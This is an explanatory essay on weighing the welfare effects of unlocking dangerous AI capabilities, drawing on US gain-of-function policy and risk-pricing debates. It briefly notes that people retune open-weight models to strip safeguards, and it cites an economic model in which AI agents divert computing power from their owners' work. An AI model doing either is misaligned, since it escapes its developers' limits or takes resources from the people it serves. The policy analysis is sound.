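# Estimating the welfare effects of unlocking dangerous but valuable AI capabilities

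## What it means to unlock a capability, and what must be counted

Some AI models can speed up the design of vaccines but could also help someone make a biological weapon. The developer of such a model must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. Releasing it may get vaccines to patients sooner, but may also make an attack more likely. Unlocking a capability means relaxing or removing a restriction on what an AI model will do or on who may use it. To estimate the welfare effect of unlocking, an analyst adds up what everyone gains and loses from the change, using a single unit such as dollars as far as possible.

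Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, faced a decision of this kind in 2026 over Fable 5, a general-purpose model that can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company at first blocked almost all biology questions. In August it narrowed the block, which cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% in the company's own testing. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly go through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, so drug developers still cannot use Fable 5 for their work. These fields are difficult to unblock because the same laboratory step can serve both beneficial and harmful work. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop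 captopril, a blood pressure drug.

### The restrictions that a developer or government can relax

A developer can keep a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, to itself. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights, code and data that anyone can download. Nobody can undo the publication of weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters many casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy stored elsewhere. Publication also lifts other restrictions, because people who have the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers have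 already tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Refusals and filters restrict what a model does for its users. Developers train models to decline some requests and run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can loosen a filter and tighten it again. It can also monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out.

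Vetted access limits a capability to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, and the developer can later revoke a user's access. In May 2026, OpenAI opened its GPT-Rosalind model to vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence and pandemic preparedness (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its Mythos-class models. These models have the same underlying capabilities as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

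A developer can restrict a model's capabilities during training by removing dangerous material from the data, so that the model never learns it. This works even for a model whose weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which filtering prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also damage useful abilities. To relax this restriction, the developer has to train on the missing material. It can later withdraw the resulting model if it hosts the model itself, but not if it has published the weights.

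Governments can order a model offline, and can reimpose the order after lifting it. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would switch both off for every customer to comply. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first, and that general access to Fable 5 followed within days.

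Even if a developer can restore a restriction, it cannot take back what users have already learned. But unlocking a capability may change little if few people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, meaning the money, skill and equipment people need to use what a developer has released. It estimates that the processors for running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with free weights, cost $200,000 or more. An analyst should therefore count the people who can actually use the capability, whether for helpful or harmful purposes.

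### The net welfare change

The thing to estimate is a difference between two worlds that are alike until the day of the decision. In one of them the developer unlocks the capability, and in the other the restriction stays. For each future year the analyst subtracts expected harm from gains, discounts the result, and sums over the years. The net welfare change is the sum for the unlocked world minus the sum for the restricted world:

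ΔW = Σₜ [(Gᵤ(t) − Hᵤ(t)) − (Gᵣ(t) − Hᵣ(t))] / (1 + d)ᵗ

G stands for gains, H for expected harm, t for the year and d for the discount rate. The labels u and r mark the unlocked and restricted worlds. A positive ΔW favours unlocking.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses nearly the same sum to rank four ways of releasing a model, but also subtracts a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. That term covers only losses that the yearly flows leave out, so an analyst who already counts the harm from circulating copies in every later year should not subtract it again. In Commey's baseline, all four policies score below zero, between −1.07 and −1.96 in arbitrary units. The negative scores are not a reason to reject any of the policies, because the model already exists and only the differences between policies matter for the choice.

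The restricted world is the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened had the restriction stayed in place, and it is easy to misidentify. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter, the alternative was Fable 5 with the broad filter, under which a biologist still got an answer from Opus 5. The gain from a newly allowed request is therefore how much better Fable 5's answer is than Opus 5's, which may be close to nothing for a question about a blood test. The 85% figure counts requests, and it could overstate the share of the value released because the requests the filter still blocks include drug development.

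*Uplift* is how much using a model increases a person's chance of completing a task, whether harmful or useful. If a researcher has a 2% chance of success alone and a 5% chance with the model, the uplift is three percentage points. This figure depends on which tools the researcher has without the model. A new model will look more powerful when compared with a search engine than with last year's model. Anthropic reserves "significant uplift" for capabilities that a malicious user "could not find anywhere else".

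*Expected harm* is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its damage. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an attack kills a million people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody dies.

To compare deaths with dollars, economists use the *value of a statistical life*, or VSL, which is the money people will give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current official figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, whom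 Gilson (2026) interviewed, starts from a VSL of $10 million and calculates that society should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of one death. The VSL comes from small risks to individuals, and using it to value the deaths of millions is a much bolder step.

*Consumer surplus* is the most users would pay for a good, minus what they actually paid. A laboratory that would pay up to $3,000 a month for a model but pays $200 has a surplus of $2,800 a month. The $200 goes to the developer, so the analyst counts it once, as revenue, and subtracts the cost of running the model. If the model's weights are free, the revenue may be zero and the surplus large. If the laboratory would pay $3,000 because the model helps it save lives, that figure already includes some of the value of those lives, so adding their full value would count part of the benefit twice.

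*Discounting* gives less weight to gains and harms that arrive later, on the grounds that people are impatient and that later generations will probably be richer. The choice of rate makes a large difference over long periods. A benefit of $1 million fifty years away is worth about $372,000 today at 2% a year, and about $34,000 at 7%. Commey's illustrative baseline rate is 35%, at which a dollar of harm ten years away counts for three cents. A rate like that suits a contest between attackers and defenders that will be over in a few years. But it would give almost no weight to most damage to future people, or to most of the benefit of slow medical research.

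In an invented example, unlocking raises the chance of the million-death attack in a single year from 100 in a million to 120 in a million. That adds 20 expected deaths, or $284 million at the official VSL. Unlocking also speeds up vaccine work, which saves 15 lives, worth $213 million, and users and the developer gain a total of $100 million more. The net gain is $29 million. But if the chance of attack rises to 130 in a million instead, the added harm is $426 million and unlocking causes a net loss of $113 million. A difference of one in 100,000 is enough to change the net gain to a net loss, and nobody can measure the yearly chance of such an attack that precisely.

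### Who gains, who bears the risk, and who decides

The total doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed among people. The developer usually decides whether to unlock a capability, but only part of the total affects its finances.

| Group | May gain | May lose | Does the developer's profit reflect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue, market position | Lawsuits, reputation | Yes |
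| Users | Consumer surplus, faster research | Privacy, money spent on a tool that fails them | Only through what they pay |
| Rivals | Published weights to study and build on | Sales | Their lost sales may show up as its gain |
| Bystanders | New medicines, safer software | Health, life or savings in an attack | Hardly, unless courts make it pay |
| Future people | Earlier discoveries | Lasting damage, misuse of copies still in circulation | Hardly at all |

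Commey writes the developer's objective as profit minus the share of the harm it has to bear. In the unfavourable version of the example above, if the developer keeps $40 million of the gains as profit and bears 5% of the harm, it expects to bear about $21 million. It therefore comes out about $19 million ahead on a release that costs society $113 million.

Several authors take this to be the normal case. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that when a firm releases a model that makes cyberattacks easier, the harm falls mainly on victims and institutions, and the firm does not fully account for it in its decision. Jones describes competition as a further pressure, a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory reasons that the others will race whatever it does, so it may as well race too, although all would be better off if all slowed down. *The Security Cost of Intelligence*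 (2026) shows formally that once part of the loss from a security breach falls on outsiders, a firm deploys at least as much capable AI as a social planner would choose.

That result depends on which effects spill over to outsiders. In that model outsiders share the losses from breaches, and the planner's objective is the firm's profit minus those outside losses. Real releases also bring benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as a patch that protects people who never bought the model. Commey allows for both and finds that the developer can err in either direction. It may restrict too much, because controlled access protects its subscription income and it does not bear the loss to outside defenders. It may also release too freely, to set a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product while others suffer the misuse. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of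 Market Discipline*, finds a similar reversal when AI agents divert computing power from their owners' work and so raise the risk of a loss common to all firms. With one industry, private investors can put too much into AI because each takes the common risk as given. In a numerical example with two industries, they put too little into one of them. Showing that a developer is too permissive therefore requires estimating the uncounted benefits as well as the uncounted harm.

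Governments may also leave out some of the people affected. An agency that counts only effects on its own country's residents will reach a different total from one that counts effects on everyone, and the June order distinguished between people by nationality.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about releasing a capability often conflate whether it is dangerous, whether its release adds danger, and whether the benefits justify the added danger. A model that can fully explain a hazardous technique may add almost no danger if other models and textbooks explain it equally well. Analysts call this added danger marginal risk. A release that adds real danger may still be worthwhile if its benefits are large enough.

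The June dispute was mostly about added danger. The US government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. This was the company's own assessment, and it had an obvious interest in the answer. In its statement, Anthropic did not estimate whether a shutdown would do more good than harm. It objected only that such a narrow finding should not be grounds for withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users.

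In biology the company made the opposite choice and blocked nearly everything. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, so it accepted that release without a filter would add danger. It judged that the possible harm, which it called potentially catastrophic, outweighed the frustration of legitimate users, but it gave no figures for that judgement either. It did compare more than two options, including holding back the whole model until the filter improved, which would have delayed everyone else by weeks or months.

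### Spread-out gains and concentrated harm

The gains in the formula are also easier to observe than the harms. A general-purpose model gives small gains to a very large number of people, so an analyst can estimate the total by surveying some users, timing some tasks, and scaling up. Most of the harm, however, may come from a few rare events. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder (2026) reports five such cases in *Anthropic report*. These are only the cases the company found and chose to describe, and possibly none of them led to a weapon, but a random sample of users would almost certainly have missed all five.

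Years without a disaster do not show that unlocking a capability was safe. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, ten years will pass without one about 99% of the time. If unlocking doubles that chance, the figure is still about 98%. Someone who compared a world that unlocked the capability with one that did not would most probably see, after a decade, gains in the first and no disaster in either, even though the expected harm each year was twice as high in the first.

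## How governments have weighed dangerous biological research

The closest official precedent for this calculation is a US assessment of laboratory research on viruses. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments while it commissioned an estimate of their risks and benefits. The analysts quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified the risk of deliberate misuse, and described the benefits only in words. In July 2026, after several rounds of rules, the government banned federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind.

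### The H5N1 dispute and the funding pause

In late 2011 *Science* and *Nature* were each reviewing a paper describing versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to model flu in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Supporters of the experiments expected them to help scientists spot dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared the experiments could lead to a laboratory accident or a weapon.

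The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research that could be misused, first recommended that the journals leave out details that could help an attacker. In March 2012 it reversed that recommendation, unanimously for a revised version of one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other, and the journals published both in full (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

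The experiments were an extreme case of *dual-use research of concern* (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The government's first DURC policy, in 2012, called for extra review of proposals that combined one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with one of seven kinds of experimental effect. The policy applied the same standard to work that might start a pandemic as to work with much smaller dangers. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set stricter conditions for H5N1, including a requirement that any virus the researchers created could also evolve naturally. Otherwise, as Epstein explains, the research would protect people only against a disease that the laboratory had made possible.

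In 2014 federal laboratories admitted that staff had shipped live anthrax samples that were supposed to be inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. That October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. People call such work "gain-of-function" research, although the term also covers many harmless experiments. Agencies could exempt a project from the pause if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

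### What Gryphon Scientific measured

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, hired a private firm, Gryphon Scientific, to analyse the risks and benefits. Its findings appear in the NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), slides from a meeting that January. Gryphon estimated how much each modification to a virus changed the risk compared with the wild type, the form found in nature. It likewise compared the benefits of the experiments with those of other research.

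For accidents, the firm multiplied the chance that someone becomes infected outside containment by the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and then by the damage from a global outbreak. It estimated the first chance using fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of equipment failures and human mistakes. It estimated the other two quantities by simulating how disease spreads. In these models, even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents led to a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks went global. The worst case was a flu virus as contagious as a pandemic strain and fatal to at least 5% of those infected, which would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain identified so far.

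Gryphon could not estimate how often someone would steal or release a virus on purpose. It calculated instead that such acts would pose as much risk as accidents if they secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years. Past thefts and similar acts had been frequent enough for the firm to conclude that security deserved as much attention as safety. It counted the misuse of published findings as a risk only where the methods were not already public. Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist on the discussion panel, objected that further research would keep producing new methods.

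The firm had also been asked for the absolute risk, meaning the chance of an accident in a given year. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* why their team at Gryphon could not provide it. Human error was the largest source of risk, but the team found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories and had to borrow most of its error rates from the aerospace and nuclear industries. The United States had no standard system for recording laboratory accidents or near misses, and nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories were operating. Ritterson and Casagrande write that without absolute numbers, the debate kept returning to the unresolved question of how much risk was acceptable.

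### Why the benefits resisted numbers

Gryphon reviewed the published arguments for and against the research and interviewed the scientists who had made them. It concluded that some of the work was indispensable, including experiments that help manufacturers grow enough virus for vaccines, and that other methods could provide some of the remaining benefits. It did not estimate how many lives the research would save.

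An analyst can list the steps by which an accident would become a pandemic and look for data on each, but can't list an experiment's possible results in the same way, because the purpose of the experiment is to find them out. After scientists reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague. The scientists later argued that their work had helped in managing the 2009 flu pandemic, a benefit no one could have forecast.

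Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, accept that research brings unexpected findings but deny that this favours dangerous research. A funder that drops a risky project can spend the money on other flu research, which may bring unexpected findings too. The relevant benefit is therefore the difference in value between two research portfolios of equal cost, one with the dangerous experiments and one without. That difference is smaller than the experiments' total benefit and no easier to measure.

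Inglesby also complained that most of the people Gryphon interviewed about benefits supported the research or worked at institutions that did, and that the firm counted risks over five years but set no time limit on benefits. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the two H5N1 teams, told the same meeting that neither the risks nor the benefits could be quantified and that any weighing of them would be subjective.

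### Forty million times apart

Lipsitch and Inglesby did put numbers on the risk of creating contagious new flu strains. US laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak, so each laboratory-year carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the two authors assumed that a new strain would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. Their result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (They put the toll of the pandemic itself at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion.)

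Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same accident reports. He calculated that his laboratory in Rotterdam, which ten people could enter, would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. His yearly probability is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's because he made seven changes to the calculation, and their effects multiply.

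| What Fouchier changed | Grounds | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline infection rate | None of the reported infections was viral; he counted by person-year | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | Assumption | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 65% effective in trials | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 80% effective in trials | 5 |
| Infected staff shed less virus | Assumption based on drug and vaccine studies | 100 |
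| Quarantine after exposure | About one contact instead of 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Assumption | 2 |

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), rejected most of these arguments. When no viral infections are seen in 2,044 laboratory-years, the usual 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is three divided by 2,044, or about 0.15%. The record therefore doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044, and the limit is close to the 0.2% they began with. The factor of 10 for better facilities was arbitrary. Many of the workers in the accident reports already had vaccines and drugs, so adjusting for that protection counted it twice. They thought vaccines and drugs together might make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, but only if someone noticed the infection in time.

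That last condition undermines the multiplication. If one infection in twenty goes unnoticed, nobody quarantines or treats that worker, so quarantine and treatment together cannot cut the average risk of spread by more than a factor of 20, even if they work perfectly in the other nineteen cases. Fouchier's two factors of 100 would instead cut it by a factor of 10,000. In the accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that led up to the exchange, staff had carried dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless. Safeguards in the original laboratory do not protect the people who receive such a sample.

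A well-run laboratory is probably safer than the average that Lipsitch and Inglesby used, and they agreed that its precautions should be taken into account. But their figure is based on actual infections, whereas most of Fouchier's reduction comes from safeguards that he assumed would work independently. He also had a stake in the answer, since the pause affected his field. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that if ferret results reveal as little about people as Fouchier now suggested, the experiments would also be less useful for predicting pandemics.

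Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, used the same accident reports in Klotz and Sylvester (2014), *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. Klotz (2015), *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, relies mostly on Gryphon's own numbers. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, and supposed that three might have gone unreported. Klotz multiplied that rate by 0.03 to allow for stricter containment, took Gryphon's 0.4% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, and assumed the pandemic would infect a quarter of humanity and kill 5% of those infected. The result is 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

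Klotz believes the true figure is about 820. Gryphon gave an infection a 2% chance of starting a local outbreak and the outbreak a 20% chance of going global, but one infected researcher can start a pandemic directly, so Klotz would drop the 2% step. Klotz also warns against expressing risk as the average time between disasters. Ten laboratories working for ten years would cause 1,640 expected deaths, even though their chance of causing a pandemic would be only 1 in 55,600.

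*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* draws a higher estimate of the danger from Gryphon's work, a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that US research of this kind accidentally causes a pandemic. Doubling this to account for misuse and multiplying by four to account for work abroad gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide.

### Putting a price on the risk

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed a method that needs no estimate of the benefits. Funders already choose between projects whose benefits nobody can quantify, by comparing scientific promise with cost. The cost they see leaves out the danger to the public, so the proposal adds it:

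1. An insurer or a state body estimates the expected harm from a project, or from a whole category of similar projects.
2. It converts that harm into money. A state body would use the value of a statistical life.
3. The laboratory pays the amount as an insurance premium or a charge, and includes it in its grant application.
4. The funder decides whether the work is still worth buying at the full price.

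Scientists continue to judge the science but leave the risk assessment to specialists. Laboratories also gain a reason to become safer, because safer ones pay less.

The table below calculates this for one laboratory-year. The rows differ only in the assumed chance of a pandemic. They all use Klotz's figure of about 91 million deaths in a pandemic and the official US value of $14.2 million per life.

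| Source of the yearly chance | Chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouchier, upper limit | 3 in 100 billion | 0.003 | $39,000 |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's figures | 1.8 in 10 million | 16.4 | $233 million |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lower limit | 1 in 10,000 | 9,100 | $130 billion |

Suppose a project costs $1 million a year and its funder would pay up to $5 million for it. The funder would go ahead at the first price but spend the money elsewhere at the second or third. The project is worth funding only if its yearly chance of causing a pandemic is below about 3 in a billion. With this method, the funder doesn't have to estimate benefits in lives or dollars, but the decision still depends entirely on whose risk estimate sets the price.

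If laboratories had to carry insurance, insurers would make that estimate, and they would lose money if they got it wrong. Laboratories would be liable for accidents even when nobody could prove negligence. After foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research site at Pirbright in 2007, prosecutors could not show that any particular party was at fault, and farmers, consumers and the government bore the costs. US nuclear operators have had to carry insurance on similar terms since 1957.

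But insurers could not pay for a pandemic. Klotz's 91 million deaths come to about $1,300 trillion at the official value, roughly ten times the world's yearly economic output. Farquhar and colleagues recognise that even the largest reinsurers would go bankrupt, and suggest capping liability for the whole industry. They expect that a high enough cap would still make laboratories suitably cautious. But with a cap of $10 billion and Klotz's probability, the fair premium is $1,800 a year, which a laboratory would hardly notice. The expected harm is $233 million, more than 100,000 times as much.

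A state charge avoids this problem because the state can collect the full expected cost without holding enough money to cover the disaster. It could also cover deliberate misuse, where a court would struggle to prove that an attacker had relied on a particular paper. Gryphon thought misuse about as serious as accidents, so insurance against accidents alone would leave out about half the risk. The charge would discourage dangerous work, but it would raise too little to compensate the victims. Ten laboratories paying $233 million a year for ten years would raise $23 billion, or about $255 for each person killed.

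Under either system, laboratories would report fewer accidents if reporting one raised what they paid. Farquhar and colleagues would forbid such increases, or leave recent accidents out of the assessment. They also note that laboratories might move to countries without a charge, and suggest that leading journals could require proof of insurance before publishing.

### From case-by-case review to a funding ban

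The government adopted neither form of pricing. In December 2017, HHS ended its part of the pause and introduced a review system called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). Reviewers considered eight criteria, including whether the virus was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the potential benefits justified the risks. They did not have to quantify the risks or benefits. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethics paper commissioned by NIH, had recommended rating each study on eight scales, including how fairly its risks are distributed, instead of setting pass-or-fail conditions.

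HHS reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such viruses. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the system was missing most of the work. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish its reviews in advance and to require senior officials to approve the experiments.

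In May 2024 the White House combined the separate rules into one policy on DURC and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" (PEPP). The new policy still required that a project's benefits justify its risks, but it dropped the condition that the virus be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers the loss of that condition important. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy.

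The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. Unlike the 2012 policy, the new one does not depend on a list of pathogens.

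Research that might fall under the definition goes to a single independent review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The researchers and their institution must submit a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to change the experiments to exclude any prohibited work. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years for violations. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed rules, and the 2025 suspension continues until those rules and the review body are in place.

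A footnote to the definition of the banned category says that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, and that this benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". A large enough benefit might therefore take a project out of the banned category, but the policy does not specify how large the benefit must be or who decides.

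The policy exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. A White House group will monitor the combination of biology and AI.

The government justifies the ban mainly by arguing that in some clear cases the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks, so nobody should do the research under any circumstances. It also wants taxpayers' money to fund work that benefits the public. The policy contains no estimate of the harm prevented by the ban or the discoveries lost because of it.

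Scientists had already objected to the earlier, milder rules, and their objections apply at least as strongly to a ban. One group argued in 2014 that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and could be done safely. Others pointed out that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a prediction. At the 2016 meeting, Kanta Subbarao of NIH said that Gryphon had understated the risk of not doing research, and Daniel Jernigan of the CDC said that his agency had used gain-of-function results to assess new flu strains in Cambodia and Egypt. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that there is no evidence these results improved the agency's decisions, because nobody knows whether the strains it singled out were more dangerous.

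A funding ban also doesn't cover privately funded research, because the government can attach conditions to its own grants but needs new laws to stop work it doesn't fund. Institutions that take federal money for life science must report privately funded research of this kind, but the policy only encourages other institutions to follow similar procedures.

### What carries over to AI models

Much of this reasoning also applies to AI. A new model's marginal risk corresponds to the risk that a modified virus adds to that of its wild type. Lipsitch and Inglesby's argument about portfolios applies to the benefits of a release, since scientists without the new model would spend their time and money on other methods. Where nobody knows how often people will attempt an attack, an analyst can calculate, as Gryphon did, how frequent attempts would have to be for the harm to match some known risk.

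Far fewer people work with dangerous biological agents than use Fable 5. In the accident reports that both sides used, about 10,000 people a year had access to such agents, in an average of 292 laboratories. A review body can spend 90 days on one of their proposals. Fable 5 has hundreds of millions of users, too many for anyone to review their projects individually. If just one user in 100 million attempted an attack each year, there would be several attempts. A regulator would have to assess the model as a whole, or limit its most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users.

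A laboratory accident also has an identifiable source that a court can hold liable. The harm from an AI model would mostly come from strangers who misuse it. Gryphon found this part of the risk hardest to quantify, and liability insurance handles it worst. Charging the developer at the time of release would suit AI better, although someone would still have to estimate the risk. Governments would also need legislation to impose the charge, because they cannot rely on grant conditions to control privately funded companies.

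The July US policy and Anthropic's filters restrict different stages of the same work. The filters cover part of the computational stage, such as molecular design, while the policy leaves that stage almost entirely unrestricted.

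## What would have happened without the release

A developer that withholds a model prevents only the harm that its release would have added, and deprives legitimate users only of what they cannot get elsewhere. Estimates of both the harm and the benefit therefore depend on a forecast of what other developers will release, and when. The AI models available for comparison change every few weeks, whereas Gryphon's baseline, the wild-type virus, changes slowly.

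### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) did the most to bring this reasoning into the debate about open-weight models, with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They measure marginal risk against closed models or older technology such as web search, and argue that researchers who don't state a baseline can examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

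They applied their six-step assessment to two kinds of misuse: automated searches for software flaws, and sexual images of real people altered without their consent.

1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the method, and the likely culprits and their resources. Those looking for software flaws range from lone hackers to states. The images mostly come from individuals, who often target people they know.
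2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers have long used automated tools to find flaws. People altered images with Photoshop, and a bot on the Telegram messaging service had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women using older techniques.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Software companies layer their protections and pay outsiders to report flaws. Online platforms can take down known images, but the software that makes them runs on ordinary computers.
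4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. The evidence on images was clear, because people were tuning open models to depict particular victims, and non-experts could then use the results.
5. *Ask how easily society can defend itself against the added risk.* Software companies can run the same tools on their own code. Nobody can stop the spread of image models that run on a phone, though authorities can go after people who distribute versions made for abuse.
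6. *State the assumptions.* The software analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software flaws and considerable for images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. Those six did not show on their own that open models add risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

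The conclusion about software soon became outdated. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations with early access to the company's Mythos Preview model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Mythos Preview is a closed model, but anyone assessing an open model of similar ability would now reach a different answer at step 4.

A developer deciding between publishing weights and hosting the model on its own servers should use the hosted version as the baseline, and should not assume that it is safe, because users get around hosted safeguards too. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework cannot settle a release decision. It does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model or the losses from withholding it, and it covers only risks that somebody has thought of. It helps estimate the difference in harm in the formula for net welfare change,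 but not the difference in gains.

### Why controls weaken over time

A marginal-risk assessment describes a single moment, while *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a simplified economic model from the US research institute RAND, describes what happens next. Once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As the cost falls, more actors decide the capability is worth it and try to acquire it. The authorities must stop all those they are unwilling to let have it, so the burden of enforcement grows and may eventually exceed what they can sustain, even if nobody relaxes the policy.

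Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability costs $1 billion to reproduce and that the cost halves every six months. Three untrusted actors would pay that much today, and their number doubles each time the cost halves. If a regulator can police 24 such actors, it reaches its limit after 18 months. An export control that doubles the cost for all of them would delay this by six months, as would doubling the number of actors the regulator can police.

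Sytsma finds that control fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. In the invented example, control fails because the capability's cost keeps falling, more actors want it at the lower price, and the regulator's capacity does not keep up. Export controls can raise the cost and better enforcement methods can stretch the regulator's capacity, but a government probably has less influence over how much other actors want the capability.

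Sytsma recommends using the time gained to control the other inputs people need to turn a capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models become common. One such input for a biological weapon is made-to-order DNA. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, want suppliers to screen orders more rigorously.

### The arithmetic of a limited window

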